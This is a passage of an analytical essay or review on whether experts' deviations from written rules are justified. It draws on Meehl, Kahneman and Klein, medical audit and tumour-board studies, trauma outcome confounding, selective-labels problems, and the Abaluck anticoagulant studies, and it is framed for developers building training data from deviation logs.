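Meehl himself gave the best-known example of such a fact. A sociologist's formula gives Professor X a .84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Sticking to the formula would be absurd. A sensible researcher would have left broken legs out of it, since hardly anyone in the data would have had one, but for this man the broken leg outweighs every other factor.

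Grove and Meehl give two reasons why ignoring the formula is safe here. Anyone can see the cast, so the fact is almost certain. Its consequence is almost certain too, because everybody knows that a man in a hip cast can't easily get about. They argue that the special circumstances clinicians invoke usually lack both kinds of certainty. A parole board member may believe that a prisoner has had a change of heart, but he can't be sure that it has happened or that it would keep the man out of trouble.

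The doctor who held off on the anticoagulant is closer to the broken-leg case than the parole board is. Her patient's use of ibuprofen was easy to establish and its danger is well known, so she needed no special intuition, and a reviewer who learned of it could check her reasoning without having treated patients. A doctor who withholds the drug because a patient "seems frail" has a weaker case, since another doctor might not see him as frail and the effect of frailty on his risk is harder to judge.

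### Firefighters and nurses

Some experts do seem to have intuitions worth following even when they can't point to a specific fact that supports them. The psychologist Gary Klein began looking for such intuitions in the 1980s among the commanders of firefighting crews, in work described in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). He and his colleagues wanted to know how commanders made good decisions with no time to compare options. They found that the commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

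A commander recognised the situation as a familiar type, and a plausible action came to mind. He imagined carrying it out in the building in front of him. He did it if it seemed likely to work and changed it if he saw a problem. He turned to another option only if he couldn't fix the first. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It let commanders use patterns they had learned over more than a decade, such as signs that a house was about to collapse.

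A study of nurses in neonatal intensive care is more directly relevant to deviations, because some of the signs the nurses used had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them closely about particular babies, they described a range of signs, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis for a training programme. In Collins's terms, much of what the nurses knew was relational, since they could put it into words when questioned closely.

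Fieldwork like this shows that experts can know things the rules leave out, but it can't show how often they are right when they depart from a rule. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare other practitioners with them. Researchers in Meehl's tradition compare experts with a formula that makes good use of the same information. This is a much harder test, because even the best commander in a brigade could do worse than a good formula.

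### Where intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked with Klein for several years to identify where they disagreed, and they found that they agreed on most of what mattered. Both saw skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings to mind a pattern the expert has learned. They concluded that this skill develops only under two conditions.

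One condition is a regular environment, in which the available signs are reliably related to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. A trader has few reliable signs of where a share price will go, because if public information could predict the change, the price would already have moved. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but their choices improve their odds.

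The expert also needs enough practice, with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

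An expert's confidence does not show whether she has met these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. It would therefore be more useful for a developer to ask experts what they had noticed and how they had learned what it meant than to ask how sure they were about a deviation.

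### Do experts see too many broken legs?

Broken-leg cases, in which an unusual fact overturns a guideline's advice, could be common even though each kind is rare. If 50 such facts were each true of one patient in 500, and occurred independently, about 9.5% of patients would have at least one. Grove and Meehl accept that rare facts might add up in this way, but deny that experts are good at recognising them.

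In the studies, clinicians were no more accurate overall than the formula, so when they disagreed with it, they must have been wrong at least as often as they were right. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians miss this because they remember the cases where they could have corrected the formula and forget those where they would have overruled a correct prediction.

This argument is sound but incomplete. Grove and Meehl themselves point out that many disagreements between clinician and formula don't involve a broken leg. In these cases the clinician has weighed the usual facts badly or inconsistently, as Goldberg's psychologists did, and may not even know what the formula predicts.

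Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula about 30 of 100 patients. In 10 of those cases she has noticed something special, and she is right in 7. In the other 20 she is being inconsistent, and she is right in 6. She is right in 13 of the 30 disagreements and the formula in 17, so the formula is more accurate overall, even though her deliberate overrides are mostly correct. If she stopped making them, she would get 4 more patients wrong. The best policy would be to follow the formula except in those 10 cases.

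In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether deliberate overrides help. They recommended that clinicians generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for overruling it. Since then, researchers have compared overrides by judges and managers with an algorithm's recommendations, and have developed a statistical test for whether experts are using private information.

A log of deviations from written rules also mixes deliberate exceptions with lapses. The deliberate exceptions may be mostly justified even if most of the deviations are errors. Filtering out every deviation would remove both kinds, as if the clinician gave up her 10 overrides along with her inconsistency. That might still be the better choice if nothing in the log distinguishes the exceptions from the lapses.

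### Which work meets the two conditions

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expertise in different occupations in 1992, and Kahneman and Klein found that his results fitted their conditions. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts showed real skill. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Shanteau found experts weak at predicting human behaviour, and much of the evidence in Meehl's tradition concerns such predictions. That is a good reason not to apply that evidence directly to firefighters.

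Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. They think professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may be very good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperatures better than hail. A developer should therefore decide how far to trust an expert's deviations on each task, rather than across the expert's work as a whole.

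Medicine is a fairly regular environment, according to Kahneman and Klein, but doctors don't always get useful feedback. Suppose an anticoagulant would cut a certain group's yearly risk of stroke from 5% to 2%. A doctor who withholds it from 20 such patients will see an average of one stroke a year instead of 0.4. She can't learn from so few strokes that she is making a mistake, and some will happen after the patient has moved away. Her intuition about who can do without the drug therefore deserves little trust, however many years she has practised. By contrast, a nurse who suspects an infection can usually check her hunch against a blood test within days.

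The same reasoning applies outside hospitals. A van driver who leaves the planned route because school traffic always blocks a street at three o'clock finds out the same afternoon whether he was right. A claims handler who grants a forbidden refund because the customer sounds honest may never find out whether the story was true. If the company later buys both sets of records, it has more reason to trust the driver's deviations than the claims handler's.

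A more regular environment favours human judgement only up to a point. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people when the available cues are only weakly predictive, because people have trouble finding weak patterns and applying them consistently. Consistency explained much of the algorithms' advantage in a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth. But algorithms also do better when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses. In such predictable work, a deviation from the rules is more likely to be an error than to be justified.

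The conditions matter less when the expert can point to a plain fact with a known effect. The sociologist didn't need years of feedback to know the effect of a broken leg. The conditions matter most when an expert departs from a rule on a feeling. Even in regular work, the cases that call for an exception tend to be unusual ones in which nobody has had much practice. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters facing a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's steel structure. Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A good commander may well see that the standard procedure doesn't fit such a fire, but could still choose the wrong alternative.

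## How often doctors' deviations survive review

To count justified deviations, medical researchers have repeatedly asked other experts to review doctors' deviations. Reviewers accepted anywhere from about a tenth to all of them, depending on the study. Some doctors may have better reasons than others, but much of the variation comes from which deviations the reviewers saw and what they accepted as a good reason.

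Arts's doctoral thesis, *Improving medical decision making* (Amsterdam, 2016), summarises a systematic review in which he and his colleagues categorised doctors' reasons for departing from guidelines on purpose. Some of the reasons were valid and involved patients' preferences or contraindications, which are conditions that make a treatment unsafe for a particular patient. The review left out doctors who had forgotten the guideline or never read it, whereas a developer's log includes them.

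### Exceptions that doctors put on record

Stephen Persell of Northwestern University and his colleagues had peers judge doctors' exceptions to quality measures one at a time. Software at a single medical centre alerted doctors when a patient's care fell short of one of 16 measures covering heart disease, diabetes and preventive services such as screening. A doctor who thought the measure didn't suit the patient could enter a medical reason.

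Doctors recorded 650 exceptions to quality measures in seven months of 2008, according to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010). In 36 of them, the doctor gave no medical reason. A panel reviewed the other 614 and judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

Easy cases raise that average. Counts in *AIM*, a Cardiovascular Business news report on the study, show that 336 of the 614 exceptions concerned preventive services, and the panel rejected only 2 of those. It accepted 241 of the remaining 278, or about 87%, and about 81% of those for diabetes. In another 12% of all recorded exceptions, the doctor said the patient didn't have the diagnosis that had set off the alert. If the doctor was right, she hadn't deviated, because the rule didn't cover that patient.

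When the researchers told doctors about the 19 inappropriate exceptions, the doctors changed the patient's care in 8 cases. In the other 11, the doctors may have ignored the feedback or had a reason to disagree with it, so the panel's judgment wasn't necessarily correct. Each review took less than five minutes, but only one in 65 led to a change in care, which is little benefit to a hospital for the effort. A developer who only wants labels might find the time acceptable, since reviewing 10,000 deviations would take doctors at most about 830 hours.

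The 94% figure is weak mainly because doctors chose which deviations the panel saw. A doctor who had forgotten a test could order it when the alert appeared, and one with a poor excuse could ignore the alert and write nothing. If doctors deviated 1,000 times and recorded a reason for 200, and reviewers accepted 94% of those, 188 deviations would be known to be justified. Nobody would have reviewed the other 800, so the true share of justified deviations could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

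### Deviations with no recorded reason

Kmetik, O'Toole and colleagues (2011), in *Exceptions to Outpatient Quality Measures for Coronary Artery Disease*, looked at some of the cases that a study like Persell's leaves out. Software checked the electronic records of 47,075 heart patients at five American practices for the drugs that four quality measures recommended, and reported a failure if it found neither a prescription nor an exception. People then read the records for a random sample of 592 apparent failures. In 74.6% of them, they found a prescription or a valid exception that the software had missed.

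The 74.6%, about 442 records, combines patients who had an exception with patients who got the drug, whose treatment was not a deviation at all. If half of those records contained a prescription, 371 real deviations remain, of which 221, or 60%, had an exception. If nearly all of them contained a prescription, hardly any of the real deviations had an exception. The figure is therefore much better evidence that software overcounts deviations than that three quarters of deviations are justified. A developer who filtered her data with a check like this one would throw out many demonstrations that had followed the rule.

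Kmetik and colleagues also found that doctors often prescribed a drug even though the patient had an exception to it. So an allergy in an untreated patient's chart doesn't prove that the allergy is why he went untreated, since his doctor may just have forgotten the drug.

Asking the professionals doesn't always settle what happened either. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response*, a trial about suspected child abuse, compared case records with a survey. One activity the guideline recommended was assessing risk by weighing the factors that endanger a child against those that protect the child. The records almost never mentioned this, yet all 49 survey respondents said they did it. They may have done it without recording it, or given the answer that made them look good.

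Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid both problems by collecting doctors' reasons at the moment of decision. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* describes their trial with 39 Dutch family doctors. When a patient with atrial fibrillation wasn't getting the treatment the guideline advised, a notification appeared on the doctor's screen. One group of doctors had to type a reason to decline the advice, and the researchers planned to have other doctors judge those reasons.

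The notification appeared 3,848 times, and doctors opened it 188 times. They responded to the advice in 76 cases, accepting it in 32 and dismissing it in 44. In the group that had to give reasons, doctors declined only five times, and only one of their explanations was usable. Of the other four, some pointed out that the software had not detected that the patient was already taking warfarin, an anticoagulant, and the rest had nothing to do with the guideline.

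Overriding a decision aid means deciding to reject its recommendation, so doctors overrode at most 44 of these 3,848 notifications. They never opened the others, or opened them and did not respond. Arts and colleagues put this down mainly to lack of time, too many alerts and the software's limitations. If a log recorded only the notification and the unchanged treatment, all these cases would look like expert judgements against the guideline.

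### Watching a trauma team

Observers in the room can record deviations that doctors don't write down. Mithra Vankipuram, Kanav Kahol and Vimla Patel first observed 10 cases handled by trauma teams, which follow a standard protocol for assessing and stabilising badly injured patients. In *Understanding Adaptive Behaviors in Complex Clinical Environments*, Vankipuram (2012) extended the work to 30 cases and found 161 deviations, or just over five per case.

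The observers compared the team's actions with the protocol and sorted the deviations into errors and innovations. They counted a deviation as an innovation if the clinician adjusted the protocol to the conditions at hand in order to work more accurately or efficiently, and as an error if it could lead to harm. The thesis also separates proactive deviations from reactive ones, and those of individuals from those of the whole team.

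The experts' deviations were a mixture of errors and innovations, while the novices' were mostly errors. In the larger study, the link between a clinician's expertise and the kind of deviation was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Experience seems to have mattered more here than in the studies of clinical prediction, where years of training made little difference. This may be because trauma teams often see within minutes whether an action has helped, so they get the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs.

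Vankipuram had two other raters apply the scheme, and their agreement was substantial. This shows that people can use the labels consistently, but not that the labels are correct. The labels also depend on what a deviation seemed likely to achieve, so a lucky shortcut could be labelled an innovation. If the observers knew who was senior, as people in a trauma room usually do, they may have been more willing to see ingenuity in a consultant's unusual move than in a trainee's, and the raters might have shared that bias.

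### When the patient says no

The highest acceptance rate comes from *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* (Gennheimer, Akhoundova and colleagues, 2025). The study examined a year of recommendations by a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who recommend treatment for individual cancer patients, at the University Hospital of Bern. The patients had myeloma, a blood cancer, or related conditions. Doctors didn't follow the board's advice on tests or treatment in 28 of 290 cases, and the researchers judged all 28 departures justified, though most weren't the doctors' idea.

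In 21 of these cases, the patient had decided against the board's recommendation. In four, the patient's situation had changed so that the advice no longer made medical sense. In two, the insurer wouldn't pay, and in one, the patient had died. None of these reasons required much clinical insight. A board's recommendation also differs from a written rule because it concerns a specific patient, and the specialists have already taken much of that patient's history into account. However, according to Gennheimer and colleagues, they often lack full information about the patient's condition, other illnesses and wishes.

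The researchers handled recommendations to join a clinical trial separately. Doctors and patients didn't act on 71 of 104 such recommendations, and the researchers could find a reason for only 29 of those departures. Across both groups, 57 of 99 departures had a known reason. The missing reasons may have been good, but counting the poorly documented cases separately made it easier to reach a 100% rate for the rest.

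*Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions*, another study of tumour boards, covers 3,815 recommendations for brain, head and neck, and soft-tissue cancers, and includes undocumented cases. Of these recommendations, 8.3% ended in a different treatment. The patient's wishes explained 36.5% of these deviations and the patient's death 26%. In 10.2%, the notes lacked enough detail to show a reason. Doctors' own decisions explained only 24.1%, and more than a quarter of those decisions corrected a recommendation that the board had based on incomplete data.

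The share of deviations judged justified can depend heavily on whether a patient's refusal counts as a good reason. *Characterising deviation from treat-to-target strategies for early rheumatoid arthritis* describes three years of treatment under a protocol for early arthritis. The researchers classed 56.7% of 896 deviations as "non-permissible". They permitted deviations caused by a drug's side effects or by another illness, but not the 221 related to the patient. Permitting those as well would have raised the permissible share from 43% to 68%. By the arthritis researchers' standard, at most 7 of the 28 departures in Bern (25%) would have been permissible, instead of all 28.

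A doctor who respects an informed refusal has a good reason to deviate. But the "patient-related" category may also include patients who missed appointments or didn't take their tablets, and in those cases the doctor didn't choose to deviate. A developer should treat these as events that happened to the doctor, since they contain no decision for a model to learn. A model can learn from a doctor's decision to respect an informed refusal, but only if the refusal appears in its input.

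### Who does the judging

The lowest acceptance rate comes from clinics in India. *Rationality of Prescriptions by Rational Use of Medicine Consensus Approach* reports on outpatient prescriptions for common respiratory and stomach infections. A committee found that 623 prescriptions, nearly 99% of the total, departed from the standard guideline, and accepted only 60 of them. Antibiotics accounted for more of the rejected deviations than any other type of drug. In about three quarters of the rejected prescriptions, the reasons for giving the drugs were inconsistent or irrational.

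These doctors did not have to flag their own exceptions, so the committee also saw careless prescriptions that a doctor would never volunteer for review. That alone could explain much of the difference from Persell's 94%. The type of drug also matters, because doctors in many countries commonly prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

The study also compared the verdicts of a clinician and a pharmacologist. They agreed on 90.4% of the prescriptions, mainly because both rejected most of them. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when two judges always agree, was just 0.14. The clinician found nearly 11% of prescriptions appropriate and the pharmacologist about 1%. In every disagreement, the clinician accepted a prescription that the pharmacologist rejected. They often disagreed about antihistamines for children with respiratory infections.

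The clinician may have known something about treating sick children that the pharmacologist didn't, or may have found a familiar habit easier to forgive. The numbers fit both explanations. Either way, a developer who asks doctors to review other doctors will probably find that more deviations survive review than one who asks pharmacologists, and will accept any mistake that the whole profession makes.

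Anticoagulants raise the same difficulty. Arts and colleagues say worry about bleeding is an important reason doctors underuse these drugs, and argue that the benefit of preventing strokes greatly outweighs that risk. Reviewers who agree with them would reject "I was afraid she would bleed" unless the doctor could point to something specific about the patient. Reviewers who share the doctor's fear might well accept it. Polling more doctors wouldn't settle which reviewers are right, but following the patients afterwards might.

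Two recent studies reversed the usual arrangement and asked doctors to judge advice based on guidelines. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, studied whether to help intensive-care patients breathe with high-flow oxygen through the nose or a ventilator connected to a mask. A statistical model suggested a treatment, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the suggestion against guidelines and the patient's notes before making its own recommendation. Critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases and found that 19 recommendations matched the guidelines, but they agreed with only 13.

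So in at least six cases, the advice followed the guideline and the physicians still didn't fully accept it. This doesn't show that the guideline is wrong for 30% of patients, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging cases. The physicians also found errors in the model's output in 11 of the 20 cases, so some of them may have objected to how the model had read the patient's notes. It's also unclear whether doctors' own choices were better. In the study's larger set of patients, 9 of the 17 who did not get the recommended high-flow oxygen later needed a breathing tube and a ventilator, compared with 46 of the 188 who did get it. But 17 patients is a very small sample, and doctors may have chosen the mask for them because these patients were sicker.

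Reviewers can also reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with medicine. *Analytical validation of Exandra* describes a test of software that recommends guideline-based treatment for type 2 diabetes. In the first round, reviewers agreed with 556 of 950 recommendations, rejected 259 and were unsure about 135. The researchers found from the comments that many rejections were for minor discrepancies, which the study's protocol did not accept as grounds for rejection. Some reviewers had apparently misunderstood how the software displayed its options. The 58.5% agreement rate is therefore weaker evidence about the guideline than it seems, and developers who collect reviewers' verdicts should also collect their comments.

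### When exceptions are worth money

Persell's doctors had no financial reason to record an exception, but English family doctors did. A national scheme tied about a quarter of their pay to 136 quality indicators, such as the control of blood pressure. Doctors could remove a patient from the calculation by reporting an exception. This protected them from losing money when an indicator didn't suit a patient, but it also let practices improve their scores by excluding patients they had failed to treat properly.

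Tim Doran and his colleagues analysed data from 8,105 practices, about 96% of those in England, and found that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *exception reporting improves pay performance benefits*. This is reassuring about large-scale cheating, but it is weaker evidence that each exception was medically sound, because a doctor can honestly exclude a patient for a bad reason.

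Interviews with doctors and practice staff show subtler effects of the money. Most practices looked more closely at exceptions near the end of the financial year, and some then checked whether they had reached their targets before deciding whether to look for more. One doctor said her practice had already met its blood pressure targets, so nobody had gone through the remaining patients to find those on the maximum treatment. Those patients qualified for exceptions that were never recorded. A practice just short of its target would probably have recorded exceptions for similar patients.

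Fear of inspection had the opposite effect. Many practices believed that the local health authority was watching their exception rates, and some doctors kept them low to avoid questions. Doctors were also more willing to report exceptions to indicators they had a low opinion of, such as a questionnaire for patients with depression. A model trained on these records would learn about the scheme's targets and the time of year as well as about patients. The developer might not suspect this, because each entry looks like a clinical judgement.

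### What a reviewer knows and doesn't know

Reviewers usually read a record after the case is over. If a doctor withheld a drug and the patient got worse a week later, they may decide that she foresaw the decline. If the patient had a stroke instead, they may decide that she should have treated him. A developer can reduce this hindsight bias by cutting off each record at the moment of the decision, but that also removes any explanation the doctor wrote later.

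Most of these studies also lack a baseline, because the reviewers saw only deviations. Kmetik's doctors often prescribed drugs to patients who had a recognised exception, and some of those prescriptions were probably mistakes even though they followed the rule, like the decision to obey the emergency procedure on Piper Alpha. If a panel accepts 90% of deviations, it matters whether it would accept 99% of the decisions that followed the rule or only 85%. Showing reviewers a mix of both kinds of decision would provide that baseline and make it harder for them to approve everything out of politeness.

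A panel can judge only what somebody wrote down, even if it is careful and reviews a trimmed record in a mixed set of cases. Nobody recorded that the 76-year-old man was taking ibuprofen for his knees, so the panel would probably call his doctor's decision an error.

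## Judging deviations by what happened afterwards

The ibuprofen that a review panel can't see may still affect what happens to the 76-year-old man. If doctors who withhold anticoagulants often have good reasons of this kind, their patients should do better than they would have on the drug. A developer might therefore drop the panel and compare outcomes between patients whose doctors broke the rule and those whose doctors followed it. This comparison is easy, but the result often depends more on how ill the patients were than on whether the deviations were right.

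### Deviations and deaths in trauma care

*Deviations from evidence-based clinical management guidelines increase mortality in critically injured trauma patients* (Rice, Morris and colleagues, 2012) compared patients in this way, using data from a trial of a clotting drug at 100 hospitals in 26 countries. The patients had serious bleeding, and their doctors had to follow protocols for damage control, transfusion and ventilation. Reviewers at a coordinating centre checked the care almost as it happened and graded departures from the protocols as minor, moderate or major.

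*Failure to Adhere to Evidence-Based Guidelines Worsens Outcomes*, Pierson's commentary on the study, gives figures for the 556 patients with complete data. Among the 53% whose care had no deviations or only minor ones, 10% died within 30 days. The death rate was 9% among the 37% with moderate deviations and 29% among the 10% with major deviations. Pierson finds it "pretty convincing" that rigid adherence to best practice saves lives.

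The figures are less convincing than that. Patients with moderate deviations had more organ failure and spent longer on ventilators, but they were no more likely to die than patients whose doctors kept to the protocols. The whole difference in deaths comes from about 56 patients with major deviations. About 16 of them died, compared with the 6 or so expected at the death rate of patients whose doctors kept to the protocols.

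Those 56 patients may also have been sicker to begin with. Doctors departed most often from the limit on tidal volume, the amount of air the ventilator pushes in with each breath. A doctor might exceed it because a patient's lungs are failing and don't clear enough carbon dioxide at the lower setting. The failing lungs then make both the deviation and the patient's death more likely, which statisticians call confounding.

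Confounding can make a harmless deviation look deadly. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 trauma patients are stable and 5% of them will die, while the other 200 are unstable and 30% of them will die. Doctors break the protocol for 40 stable and 60 unstable patients, and this has no effect on who survives. Of the 100 patients with deviations, 20 (20%) die, compared with 80 (9%) of the other 900. Even if breaking the protocol cut the unstable patients' risk of death from 30% to 20%, the death rate with deviations would be 14%, still higher than 9%.

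Rice and colleagues used regression, which can adjust for differences between patients, but only those that somebody recorded. A doctor at the bedside may see that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. The major deviations may still have been harmful. The ventilator limits largely follow those of an earlier randomised trial, which is better evidence for them than the deaths in this study.

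The causal reading has spread anyway. The European guideline *Management of bleeding and coagulopathy following major trauma* cites a threefold increase in mortality with major deviations as evidence that deviating from treatment pathways increases deaths. Baylor Scott & White Health's headline *Increased Healthcare Compliance Reduces Risk Of Death, Says Baylor Trauma Research* similarly presents an association as a causal claim. The research found that each 10% increase in compliance went with a 14% lower risk of death.

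Other comparisons have found no such benefit. *Hospitals' compliance with guidelines for treating brain injuries doesn't guarantee better outcomes*, by Dawes, reports that a study of all 14 trauma centres in Los Angeles County found no evidence that compliance lowered mortality. Comparing hospitals avoids some of the confounding between individual patients, but hospitals also differ in whom they treat, and 14 is a small number.

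*Improving the Compliance of Massive Hemorrhage Protocols Through Education* reports that patients with severe bleeding who survived the first 24 hours had received care that followed the protocol more closely than the care of those who died, with median compliance scores of 8 and 7. But when the hospital trained its staff to follow the protocol better, mortality was 42.3% before the training and 42.5% after it, even though the later patients were somewhat less ill on a standard severity score. Early deaths may explain part of the difference in compliance, because a patient who dies within an hour can't receive the protocol's later steps and his care then looks incomplete.

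### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even with perfect records of how ill each patient was, a developer would see only one outcome for each. If a man with atrial fibrillation goes without an anticoagulant and has a stroke, nobody can find out whether the drug would have prevented it. Trials suggest that anticoagulants prevent about 68% of strokes in such patients, so roughly one in three of the strokes among untreated patients would have happened even with the drug.

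A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about a decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of decisions, argues that outcomes can stand in for quality only under strong assumptions, including that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities. Averaging over thousands of decisions removes much of the luck, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently.

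Sometimes the decision also determines whether anyone sees the relevant outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A judge can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only by releasing him.

Suppose a written rule requires judges to detain defendants with a high risk score. They release 60 of 100 such defendants anyway, and 12 of the 60 fail to appear. Nobody knows how many of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear, so if the judges had released all 100, the total could have been anywhere from 12 to 52. We therefore can't tell from the 12 failures whether the judges detained the worst risks or did no better than choosing at random. When a rule calls for release and a judge detains the defendant instead, there is no record at all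 of whether the defendant would have appeared. A developer can thus use outcome data to see some of the harm from lenient deviations, but not to tell whether the harsh ones were necessary.

Medicine has the same problem under an older name, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to Begg and Greenes (1983). Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mostly to patients they already suspect of having it. If a doctor breaks a rule by not testing a patient, the patient's record will show no disease, whether or not the patient had it.

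Statistical methods can narrow the uncertainty, but they rely on assumptions about how people decided. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for how well an algorithm would do compared with a judge who sees more than the record contains. It can give a single figure if which outcomes are missing depends only on the recorded facts and chance. A developer who suspects that experts deviate because of private information can't safely make that assumption.

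Filling in the missing outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether he would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that several ways of labelling such patients were equally defensible. Models trained on the different labels did about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but could give drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened if life support had continued. This is a reasonable way to get some evidence, but it has the same weaknesses as the review panel.

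A developer could ignore outcomes and score decisions by whether they follow the guideline, but this would count even justified deviations as errors. The position paper *Position* (2026) criticises medical AI for relying on guidelines in this way, because they set generic professional standards and don't describe the best treatment for each patient. Randomised trials are a better alternative. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the untreated patients show what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

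### Thousands of doctors and a stroke score

In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2022), Jason Abaluck, Leila Agha, David Chan, Daniel Singer and Diana Zhu used trials to judge whether doctors who departed from the guideline on anticoagulants knew something it left out. They studied 113,270 American veterans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and the nearly 5,800 doctors who treated them between 2002 and 2013.

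The guideline used a score called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. From 2006, American guidelines recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two points or more. Those with no points were to take aspirin, and those with one point could take either drug. A 76-year-old with high blood pressure scores two, so his doctor should prescribe an anticoagulant.

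The researchers searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score, to separate ignorance of the guideline from disagreement with it. Before that date, doctors prescribed anticoagulants to about half of their patients, almost regardless of their scores. Afterwards, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for those with higher scores. But doctors who had mentioned the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so most of the deviations were not due to ignorance of the rule.

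The researchers then needed to know what the drug would have done for each veteran. They pooled eight randomised trials and used machine learning to find groups in which patients given an anticoagulant had far fewer strokes than untreated patients. The algorithm could use the factors in the CHADS2 score and others, such as weight, smoking and blood pressure.

A programme like this can easily pick up patterns that are due to chance. To check for this, the researchers made predictions from seven trials and tested them on the eighth, leaving out each trial in turn. Patients with larger predicted benefits did benefit more, but the differences were only about half as large as predicted, so the researchers scaled the predicted differences down. After that correction, the drug cut a veteran's yearly stroke risk by about 6 percentage points near the top of the range and 3 near the bottom. The CHADS2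 score accounted for about half of this variation.

An anticoagulant also causes serious bleeding, and the researchers looked for patients it harmed more. They found no reliable differences in the trials, so they assumed it raised every patient's risk of a bleed by the same 1.8 percentage points. This assumption seemed technical, and it matched how guidelines already worked.

On these estimates, giving the drug to all the veterans would prevent 409 strokes and cause 187 bleeds per 10,000 patients in a year. The doctors gave it to 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of those strokes, about the same as if they had chosen patients at random. With the same number of prescriptions, strictly following the CHADS2 ranking would have prevented 14% more strokes. Strictly following an improved guideline, which used everything the programme had learned from the trials, would have prevented 22% more.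 Making every doctor aware of the existing score, but leaving the decision to them, would have made almost no difference.

The team's estimate of the gain fell from 47% in the first version of the paper, *Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine* (2020), to 24% in a 2021 revision and then to 22%.

Abaluck and colleagues looked for signs of private information, which could undermine their conclusion. If doctors could see who would gain most from the drug, the kinds of patient they preferred to treat should have gained more in the trials than the programme predicted, but they didn't. The researchers also added dozens of facts from the veterans' records that might worry a doctor, including falls, dizziness, kidney failure, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeds. These facts explained very little about which patients got the drug.

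These checks cover only facts that appear in a record. Both would miss a patient who takes ibuprofen and tells only his doctor. The researchers acknowledged that if doctors did have private information, the simulations would understate how well they had done. They still concluded that most departures weren't justified by any difference in benefit they could measure.

The team had one piece of supporting evidence from outside their data, a 2003 survey in which doctors overestimated the rate of brain bleeding from warfarin, the usual anticoagulant, more than tenfold. Exaggerated fear of bleeding therefore seemed common, and the team treated it as one possible cause of the deviations.

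### The same doctors under another assumption

In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion about the same doctors after they stopped assuming that the drug harms everyone equally.

The trials could not support that assumption, because they included too few patients to show who was harmed most and tended to exclude those at high risk. Without treatment, about 2.7% of the trial patients had a bleed, compared with a predicted 5% of the veterans. The researchers also found that the veterans who stood to gain most from the drug tended to have a higher risk of bleeding even without it, which makes sense because old age and other illnesses raise both risks.

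They therefore judged the doctors under two scenarios. In scenario A, the harm from the drug is unrelated to how much a patient benefits. In scenario B, the harm is proportional to the patient's risk of bleeding without the drug. If everyone takes the drug, the total number of bleeds is the same in both scenarios, but in scenario B more of them happen to patients with the highest CHADS2 scores.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Two groups are the same size, but one is older and sicker, with an 8% risk of bleeding before treatment, and the other is younger and fitter, with a 2% risk. In both scenarios, the drug raises the risk by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

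| Per 100 patients treated | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused in scenario A | Bleeds caused in scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, sicker group | 6 | 1.80 | 2.88 |
| Younger, fitter group | 3 | 1.80 | 0.72 |

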